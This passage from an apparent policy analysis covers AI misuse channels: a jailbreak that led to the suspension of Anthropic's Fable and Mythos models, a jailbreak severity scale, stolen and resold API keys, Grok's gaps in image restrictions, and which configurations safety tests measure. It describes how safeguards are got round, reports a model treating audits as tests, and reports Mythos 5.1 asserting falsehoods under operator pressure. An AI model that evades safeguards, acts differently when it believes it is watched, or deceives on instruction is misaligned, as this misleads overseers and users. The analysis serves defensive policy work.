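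Anthropic had also warned that the abilities behind the filters were too dangerous to release to everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that the company had supplied the legal grounds for the order by describing its product as a munition.

However, officials had not reacted this way to other models. According to CNAS, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, yet GPT-5.5 faced no comparable order. If the reason is that GPT-5.5 was less capable, so a jailbreak of it exposed less, then the test is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, and the published evidence on that favours Anthropic. Officials could have had Amazon's prompts run on GPT-5.5 before they sent the letter.

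### How the models returned

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms the next day and was due to follow on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

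The new classifier stopped the technique almost completely, but Anthropic did not say how many extra false positives it caused. If the technique really exposed nothing dangerous, programmers everywhere got a less useful product and very little added safety. Anthropic presumably accepted this because it needed the order lifted. Later that month, the research group FAR.AI did not break Fable's safeguards in a test, but broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

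Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government testing.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Shortly after Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

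| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | One software flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
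| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

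Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon technique would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The deciding axis is the one on which Anthropic had defended itself, which is convenient for the company, but the rule is sensible because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can do little harm. Deciding what to compare is harder, because an assessor who tests only the examples in the original report could give a zero to a technique that also works on much more dangerous requests.

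CNAS would instead assess jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which Anthropic's draft doesn't treat separately, concerns whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. CNAS would also have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry and match the response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks or an end to public access. Government assessment seems better than letting developers assess their own failures, provided the agencies can work within days.

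The industry had not settled on a standard scale for rating jailbreaks by November 2026. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was proposing one modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The proposed criteria resemble Anthropic's.

Adoption would also require companies to accept jailbreak reports. Most exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic's new programme for Fable lets anyone submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and also report it to other affected companies, but it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

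### Telling American users from foreign ones

The order's terms allowed US citizens to keep using both models. But Anthropic could have kept the models online only through a separate channel for Americans, and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location, but doesn't establish nationality. Blocking foreign addresses would cut off an American on holiday in Spain and admit a Spanish student in Ohio. A specialist quoted by ClearanceJobs (2026) said that blocking by location can't satisfy a rule based on citizenship.

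With more time, Anthropic could have asked individual users for passports, as developers already ask for identity documents in their trusted-access programmes. But many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship.

API access is much harder to divide by nationality. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company's internal tools, automated agents and customer products may all send requests to the model. Under US export rules, access by a foreign employee inside the country can also count as a "deemed export". A software firm in Texas might therefore have to establish the nationality of everyone whose requests reach the model through its products, and Anthropic would have to trust the firm's answer.

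The shutdown supports the view that a channel exists only if the developer can tell its users apart. It is an imperfect test, because officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable altogether, and the nationality rule may have been the quickest legal way to achieve that. The government and Anthropic could open a Mythos channel for approved organisations within two weeks because identifying an organisation was easier than determining the nationality of millions of users. Anthropic hasn't said whether those organisations had to keep their foreign employees away from the model until the order ended.

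Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor way to identify dangerous users, because it would have admitted an American thief and excluded a British hospital's security team. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, criticised the government for shutting out allies such as Britain while favouring exports of advanced AI chips to China. The order makes more sense as protection against foreign intelligence services. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concern about unauthorised Chinese access contributed to the order.

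### Limits by country and company ownership

Developers were limiting access by country long before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of where they offer their services, and neither list includes mainland China. The companies can enforce these limits using internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details.

In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. Without this rule, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic can check who owns a large corporate customer fairly easily, but a small shell company can hide its owners, and a reseller can hide who is using the model.

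These limits work better against honest users than determined ones. A virtual private network can make a user appear to be in another country, and intermediaries sell access to accounts opened elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, even though it didn't sell Claude in China. Country and ownership rules still make large-scale use more expensive and give the developer a clear reason to close an account. But a developer that relaxes other safeguards because a customer appears to be in an approved country is relying on weak evidence.

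### Why a flaw in Fable closed Mythos

Amazon's technique got past Fable's cyber filters. The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence already had those filters lifted, so the technique gave them nothing new. Their access depended on vetting, which the Amazon report wasn't about. They still lost access because of a fault in Fable, which they didn't need.

The shared weights probably explain much of this. An official who thought the model's abilities had become too easy to reach had little reason to distinguish between its two product names. The reported worry about Chinese access could also have applied to Mythos directly, so the flaw in Fable may not have been the only cause. The shutdown didn't spread to Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models, so customers could switch to those.

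The two channels also reopened at different times. From 1 July, anyone in a country Anthropic serves could use Fable, while Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations. Vetted users abroad, such as foreign companies Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing, therefore waited longer for Mythos than the general public did for Fable.

A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing with the government in advance on separate conditions for suspending each type of access. Officials could then suspend the public version after a serious jailbreak but let vetted defenders keep their access, unless there was evidence that the vetting had failed too.

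## How misuse moves to the channel with the weakest safeguards

If a developer closes or tightens one channel but leaves another open, some of the people it meant to stop will try the open one. A safeguard's effectiveness therefore depends partly on what other options those people have.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a misuser would gain V from success. An attempt in a given channel succeeds with probability p and takes c in money, time and effort. The expected gain is pV − c. The misuser picks the channel where this is highest, or gives up if it is negative everywhere. The table uses invented numbers, with V = 100.

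| Channel | p | c | Expected gain | If p in the app halves | If the stolen account costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard API | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stolen vetted account | 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At first the misuser buys the stolen account. Halving the chance of success in the app, perhaps with a better classifier, doesn't change this choice because the misuser wasn't going to use the app. If tighter account security raises the price of the stolen account to 60, the misuser moves to the API.

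The misuser's chance of success has dropped from 60% to 5%, so the move to another channel doesn't mean the security measure failed. The developer hasn't changed any filters, and the average chance of success across the three channels is still about 22%. The remaining risk depends on the best channel still open to the misuser, so the average is a poor measure of it.

The result also depends on how much the misuser values success. If the account costs 60, anyone who values success at more than about 105 would still choose it over the API. For someone who values success at 1,000, the API would be the better choice only if the account cost more than 552. Extra costs mostly deter people with modest aims, while a well-funded spy agency may pay them.

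### Stolen business accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, criminals worked through other people's accounts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys from organisations they had broken into and moved their attack work onto those keys. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys.

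A criminal can sell a stolen key or use it for computing at the owner's expense, and the activity will appear to come from the owner. None of these benefits requires looser filters. A thief with an ordinary business key will usually get the same refusals as the business, so in the model the theft mainly lowers c. It may also raise p a little if the developer is slower to suspect an established customer than a new one.

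Stealing access to a model can save misusers a lot of money. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports findings from Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, its incident-response business. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. One resale service charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use while running up almost $1 million in costs for a victim. Intruders also turned on AI services that several victims had never activated, so a company's account can become a channel for misuse even if the company doesn't use the model.

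Thieves also target individual accounts. In August, Anthropic began locking people out of Claude accounts after malware had stolen their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). Okta, which sells login software, searched one collection of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found login tokens from machines in 162 countries. Thieves could in theory use the unexpired tokens to get into AI accounts.

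A stolen trusted-access account would be more dangerous, because it would come with looser safeguards. The nearest documented case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected defenders in April. The Next Web reported that a private group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and was still using it two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. If the group got in that way, it never had to pass the checks on Project Glasswing's members.

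In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously attacked hotel-booking companies stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, it tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit the idea that a restricted model is hard for an outsider to reach and much easier for someone who already works for a supplier.

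### Resale and fake accounts

Misusers can also get access by opening accounts under false pretences. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the three Chinese AI companies that copied Claude's abilities obtained more than 16 million exchanges with it through resellers, which spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

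People setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited education accounts and programmes for security research and startups. The model predicts this choice, since developers make entry cheaper or easier for groups they want to help. Okta found the same pattern in cloud marketplaces when it examined services that sell AI access at 70% to 90% below the subscription price. One advertised that it used free credits for new Amazon cloud accounts, and another claimed to use credits meant for startups.

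The large clouds also differ in how they let customers adjust content filters, so someone planning misuse might choose a cloud for its weaker filter. None of these cases shows anyone doing that. The resellers appear to have chosen clouds for the free credits, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that their buyers are often developers looking for cheap access.

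Copying a model also departs from this simple account. Unlike a burglar, who needs only one way in, someone collecting training data gains from every answer, and so will use every channel where the answers are worth the expense. Closing one of these channels reduces the number of answers collected, at least until the copier moves the traffic elsewhere, which can happen quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

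Black-market prices give some idea of what it costs to get access through a stolen account. Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to Google research reported by SecurityBrief US. Google attributes the rise to demand, driven by the cost of premium models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that better security has made accounts scarcer. Access is still cheap. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (龙) reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told the Financial Times that sellers offer discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account, so a ban does little more than delay the buyer.

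However, the advertised price doesn't reflect the risk of being cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that was really another company's model, and stole its customers' login details. Resellers can also read every prompt that passes through their service, which is a risk for criminals and honest programmers alike.

### The restrictions on Grok

Users can switch channels without stealing or faking anything if the developer leaves another route open. Elon Musk's company xAI did so in January 2026 with its chatbot Grok, which people can use on his social network X or through a separate website and app. Users had been asking Grok to "undress" photographs of real women and children. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

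On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. But the limit applied only to requests made in replies to Grok's account, according to Gold's *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*. Any user could still press an "edit image" button on pictures posted to X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok's separate app also still made images for users without a subscription.

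X announced stricter rules a few days later. The table combines the press accounts of both steps.

| Route | After 9 January | After the second announcement, by 15 January |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Grok's account on X | Paying subscribers only | X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes |
| Other Grok features on X | Image editing open to all users | X promised to block new images of this kind where they are illegal |
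| Separate Grok website and app | Open and free | X announced no change |

The second step also left gaps. Matthews (2026) reported that journalists at The Verge could still make such edits on 15 January. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, said Grok's own website still produced nudity that Grok on X would not. TechSpot noted that the first restriction had left editing available on X's desktop site and in its mobile app.

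These reports show that other routes stayed open after both announcements, but not how many people switched, because none includes counts of the images made through each route before and after. Some switching seems very likely, since the alternative was free and carried the same brand.

Even so, the first restriction may have done some good. Grok's replies on X are public, so an image made there could reach the victim and her followers immediately. An image made in a separate app reaches them only if someone posts it. Payment also gives the company a better idea of who made the request. But X's first restriction didn't forbid the abuse, so anyone who paid for a subscription could still request the same images.

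Musk's companies ran all of these routes and could have put the same block on each. That would have been much easier than stopping a network of thieves and resellers.

### When the model is wrong

Many people who misuse a model don't compare channels. Suppose that 1,000 people each make one harmful request in the app and give up if it refuses. If each request has a 2% chance of succeeding, about 20 people succeed, and halving that chance stops 10 of them. The app's filter matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to the misuser in the first example. It matters most for impulsive requests, such as those from an angry teenager or someone in a crisis. Companies select the most notable cases to publish, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own report, so the people in published cases are unusually persistent.

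The model also leaves out the risk of getting caught, unless c includes it. If a misuser applies for a vetted account under a real name and faces a 30% chance of a penalty worth 100, the expected gain falls by 30, so the account in the example goes from a gain of 20 to a loss of 10. Identity checks can therefore deter misusers even when they can't detect bad intentions.

Someone who uses a stolen account avoids much of this risk, because the trail leads first to the account's owner. But it may still lead to the thief. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network called Storm-2139, whose members used exposed customer credentials to get into AI accounts, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December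 2024 and won a court order to seize a website the network relied on. Members then started blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. By February 2025 Microsoft had publicly named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Their anonymity probably protected them less than they had expected, though it is unclear whether any of them will face a court.

Channels also differ in what they let a misuser do, so V varies. Claude Security returns only findings and patches, so a stolen login is less useful for an attack. But an older model with weaker filters may be good enough. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers, and only one case of misuse of any kind, which was distillation. The cyber attackers it did find used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This fits the idea that misusers settle for a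 less protected model when it is capable enough. However, Fable had been publicly available for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

### Making stolen access less useful

Developers should start with the route that offers misusers the most, which in the example is the stolen vetted account. An address list can protect it by making the service accept requests only from the customer's own internet addresses, so a stolen key won't work from anywhere else. OpenAI already requires such a list for API use of GPT-6 Cyber, and Unit 42 recommends similar network limits for ordinary businesses. Its investigators have seen criminals add exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, so an automatic limit is better than one that depends on someone noticing the theft.

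Hardware keys make it very hard to sign in as someone else, but they don't protect API keys, which programs use without signing in, or sessions that malware steals after sign-in. Okta therefore also recommends replacing permanent API keys with short-lived tokens. It reports that it has never seen passkeys, which work much like hardware keys, in the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because fraudsters have little reason to attack services that require passkeys while so many others don't, and because Okta sells the technology.

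Spending caps limit the damage when other measures fail. A cap of $1,000 a day would stop a thief from running up $100,000 overnight, and a reseller would need many more victims to serve the same customers. Mandiant and Google recommend caps, along with keys that work only for particular models. But a thief who takes over an administrator's account may be able to remove the cap and switch off alerts.

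Many providers set no limit by default, and Unit 42 says that victims have little chance of recovering the money. Providers are best placed to set safe defaults, but their customers usually bear the loss. A low default cap that customers must ask to raise would protect businesses that have never thought about the problem, though it would occasionally interrupt service for those that grow quickly.

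### Detection and limits that cover every channel

When an attacker uses accounts at several companies, each company sees only part of the activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group using tools that pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Retaining traffic helps a developer connect requests across sessions, but it doesn't show what the same group is doing with other companies' models.

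Developers can fill some of this gap by exchanging technical signs of abuse, such as the addresses that resale services use. Anthropic says it shares such signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped it identify the companies behind the copying. But with sharing, one company's false positive could lock an honest customer out of several services at once. Developers should therefore investigate an account when they receive a shared warning, rather than close it on that evidence alone.

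If a limit applies in every channel, misusers can't avoid it by switching channels. Refusals trained into the model's weights work this way, as do filters that the developer runs behind every product, and monitoring can too. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to give customers equivalent controls whether they buy Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Once all the versions are available, a misuser should gain little by switching between them.

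The drawback is that such limits also apply to everyone with a good reason to do what they prohibit. That hardly matters for sexualised images of real people made without their consent, so X had little reason to restrict them channel by channel. It matters a lot for exploits, because security testers need to write them. A developer that wants to serve those testers has to leave one channel looser than the rest and spend more on protecting it.

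### The floor set by downloadable models

A misuser can also leave the developers' channels. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it without outside filters or logging. Suppose such a model offers a 4% chance of success at a cost of 2, for an expected gain of 2. Once the vetted account costs 60 and the API's expected gain falls below 2, the misuser switches to the downloaded model. Tightening the API further then has no effect on the misuser but still inconveniences legitimate customers.

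Some attackers already seem to prefer open-weight models. SiliconANGLE reported that Google observed activity suggesting that an alleged China-linked group ran such models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial APIs. The group may have cared more about secrecy than about having the best model.

As with the flaws in the Amazon report, blocking a request achieves little if a downloaded model could answer it just as well. Safeguards on stronger abilities still matter, partly because a published copy of a commercial model increases what everyone can do with downloaded models. If someone makes that copy through a fraudulent startup account, it can help people who never used the original developer's service and whom no developer can suspend.

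## Which version do safety tests measure?

A developer would have to test every channel to find the weakest one. In practice, developers test a few configurations (combinations of weights, instructions, tools and filters) and publish the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The configuration can change the results a great deal. When Anthropic sent harmful requests to Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, 5.3% of the replies gave some harmful help, compared with 0.5% when it used the system prompt from claude.ai.

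### Four configurations

Developers often measure dangerous abilities with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the trained refusals. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester can't tell whether it could. But the helpful-only version's weights differ from those of the product, so the results don't show how often the product would help someone dangerous.

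In a bare API test, the developer runs the finished weights with no system prompt and no filters, so the test measures only the refusals the model learned in training. The filters still apply to ordinary API customers, so the test can make their access look more dangerous than it is.

Testing the API with its filters on shows what gets past the model and the filters together. The result is a fair guide for an operator that writes no system prompt. It is less reliable for an operator whose system prompt tells the model to be stricter or more permissive.

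The finished app adds the developer's system prompt, tools, memory and account settings to the model. Some safeguards exist only in the app, which is why Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT with real accounts. But when an app refuses a request, an outside tester often can't tell whether the model's weights, the prompt or a filter caused the refusal. The developer can also change the app the day after a test.

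Tools can matter more than filters for ordinary tasks. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop and analyse the images with code. A test without tools can badly understate what the same model can do in an app that provides tools.

### What the system cards cover

The table shows the configurations that Anthropic used for the main tests in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

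| Test | Weights | Prompt, tools and filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trials on biological and chemical weapons | Generally an earlier helpful-only version | Web search and research tools |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only version | Varies by test |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final version | Varies by test |
| Hacking ability | Final version | API with safeguards off |
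| Resistance to cyber jailbreaks | Final version | Fable's filters on |
| Harmful requests | Final version | No production filters; run without a system prompt and again with claude.ai's |
| Main behavioural audit | Final version | No fallback to other models |
| Smaller repeat of the audit | Final version | Fable with all filters and fallbacks; Mythos without cyber filters or fallbacks |
| Coding and office benchmarks | Final version | Fable or Mythos, depending on the test |

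These choices mostly suit each test's purpose, and Anthropic describes them in unusual detail, though not always consistently. In its summary of the tests for catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it ran all of them on the final Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says many of the biology results came from the earlier helpful-only version, which it considers representative.

Anthropic found that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks. It also thinks some errors its experts noticed, such as guessed doses, may be more common in that version than in the finished model. Both problems could make the model look less dangerous in tests than it is.

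The behavioural audit shows why a result for one configuration may not apply to another. An AI investigator puts the model through thousands of invented scenarios and looks for deception, help with misuse and other bad behaviour. In June, Anthropic audited Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share an underlying model. For version 5.1, it repeated part of the audit with Fable's filters and fallbacks turned on, running about 720 investigations instead of 4,100.

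Fallbacks made the results slightly worse on several measures. Anthropic attributes this to cases where a less well-aligned model answered in place of Fable 5.1. A fallback model is also less capable, so it is less useful to someone planning harm. The June inference was roughly right, but it left out the other models that answer under Fable's safeguards.

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult requests taken from its products and from human red-teaming. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds to these more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests. Requests from real users are a good guide to what a model will encounter, but a weaker guide to new kinds of misuse or to channels whose traffic the developer doesn't store.

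Developers sometimes use one configuration's test results as evidence about another. OpenAI ran most of its GPT-5.5 safety tests on the standard setting and generally treated the results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power for each answer. That is reasonable for tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but the extra computing power could help it finish a dangerous task.

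A developer can choose the right configuration to test and still make a mistake in setting it up. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding that it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. OpenAI recorded the correction in a public change log, so readers could see which figures to stop using.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical capability levels by the harm a model could do "without additional mitigations". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for the older Gemini 3 Pro for details of how it tests content safety, so readers have to work out whether the test set-up changed between the two models.

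### How filters change a benchmark score

The gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores shows how much the filters reduce performance on ordinary work. Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that the model carries out by typing commands. That is a difference of a little over three tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 10 points.

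The tasks include physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) writes that cyber filters caused the loss even though the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. If so, the gap mostly measures false positives, and that measure is more useful to an engineer choosing a model than a count of blocked hacking requests.

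The size of such a gap depends on what happens after the filters flag a task. Suppose the filters flag 10% of the tasks in a benchmark. The full model would have solved 60% of those tasks, and the fallback model solves 20%. The filters lower the score by 10% × (60% − 20%), or 4 points. If the tester instead gives every flagged task a zero, the score falls by 10% × 60%, or 6 points, even though the weights and filters are the same.

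Anthropic used both methods in its system card. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, an Opus model took over when the safeguards intervened. Anthropic acknowledges that the zeros probably lowered Fable's OSWorld score. The zeros also make that score a poor guide for a customer who has set up the fallback.

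A fallback model often handles only part of a task. In one set of experiments, teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuilt software from a finished program and its documentation. Opus 5, the fallback, completed at least one step in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all steps. Filters have many more chances to trigger in a long task than in a short chat, so Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, is a poor guide for someone running agents all day.

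The gap was much smaller in a later test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks written by scientists, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, but 0.7 points is about half a task and could easily be chance. The result also doesn't prove that the filters had improved since version 5.1, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

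A reader who skims the results for version 5.2 could easily misjudge what Fable can do. Most scores in the first column are for Fable 5.2, but the cybersecurity and protein design scores are for Mythos 5.2, so a buyer of Fable won't get the 85.1% that Mythos scored on protein design. The Opus 5.5 scores in the same rows are "without safeguards". On one cybersecurity test, the GPT-6 Astra column gives the score of a different model, GPT-6 Cyber, and each company's score comes from its own set of tasks. Anthropic labels all of these differences.

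### How outside evaluators scored Fable 5

As soon as Fable came out, independent evaluators had to decide what counted as one of its answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares their methods. Those who used Claude Code had to search a separate log for the requests that had gone to Opus 4.8. Those who used the API had to choose between turning on the fallback and scoring each refusal as a failure.

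Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks, published scores for Fable 5 with and without credit for Opus's answers.

| Test | Opus answers flagged requests | Flagged requests count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but on GPQA Diamond Fable dropped from second place to 94th. The two science scores differ by 37.6 points because Opus correctly answered that share of the questions in Fable's place. About 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable therefore came from an older model. A chemistry student using the app would have got a good answer whichever model responded, but an operator that hadn't set up the fallback would have got no answer to many of these questions.

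Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also separated the tasks Fable completed alone from those on which Opus took over. The pass rates were 22.8% and 17.6%, respectively. The tasks Opus took over may have been harder to begin with, so the five-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the switch. To measure that effect, the evaluators would have needed to run the same tasks on Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public.

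All these results reflect the filters Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter, so a new test of Fable on science questions should show a smaller loss. If an evaluator publishes only the model's name and a score, readers cannot tell which filters it tested.

### What a system prompt changes

The best numbers comparing the app with the API come from Anthropic, which sent the same kinds of harmful request to several Claude models in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It left out the production filters, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of claude.ai's system prompt.

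| Measure, Fable 5.1 | API without a system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate behaviour in longer conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |

The prompt made the model much safer and only slightly more likely to refuse a harmless request. It also changed which model looked best. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help more often than any of the other four Claude models tested when it had no system prompt, but with claude.ai's prompt it nearly tied with Fable 5 for the best result.

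The 5.3% failure rate on the API looks worse than it is, because Anthropic graded strictly and many of the failures came from conversations about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer, an answer that a harm-reduction charity might want. The child-safety result is more worrying. Anthropic advises API developers to add safety instructions to their own system prompts.

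An operator's prompt can also make behaviour worse. The MASK test measures whether a model will contradict what it believes when a prompt pushes it to. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under this pressure than other recent Claude models. It followed system prompts that asked it to claim, for instance, that the moon landing was faked, because it judged the request to be low-harm. A test with no system prompt, or with Anthropic's own, would have missed this problem.

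The app can also behave differently because a real user is present. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic analyzed Mythos 5.2's internal workings and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, even testing a perfect copy of the app would give overly reassuring results.

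### Channels that outside testers rarely reach

Anyone can open a consumer account or pay for the API, so most independent results come from those channels. To test a restricted channel, an evaluator has to meet the same conditions as customers. For a vetted channel, that means qualifying as a security or life-sciences organisation. The evaluator also risks losing the account, because a test that tries to get past the remaining safeguards looks much like misuse.

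Zero data retention requires a business contract and the developer's approval. Without it, evaluators may decline to test a model through an ordinary channel. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it didn't want to share the puzzles under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. A zero-retention account would have solved the problem, but Anthropic didn't allow one for Fable at the time.

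Government editions are even harder to access. Testers may need a security clearance, and secrecy rules can stop them from publishing their findings. The agency that uses the model can run its own tests, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but the public doesn't see the results.

Government institutes get more access than other outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute had a short period to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government's testing centre compared the filters before and after the June suspension. Anthropic says its outside evaluators may receive versions of a model with its harmlessness training, without it, or both. This lets them measure abilities they couldn't see through a public account. But having both versions doesn't give them access to every channel. An institute could test both thoroughly and still not know whether a bank's zero-retention monitoring would catch a slow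 attack.

Readers also need to know who did the testing. Mowshowitz criticised Google for not naming the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3. If Google had named them, those organisations could at least have confirmed that they ran the tests and had no urgent objection to the release.

### Testing the most dangerous version or the one people use

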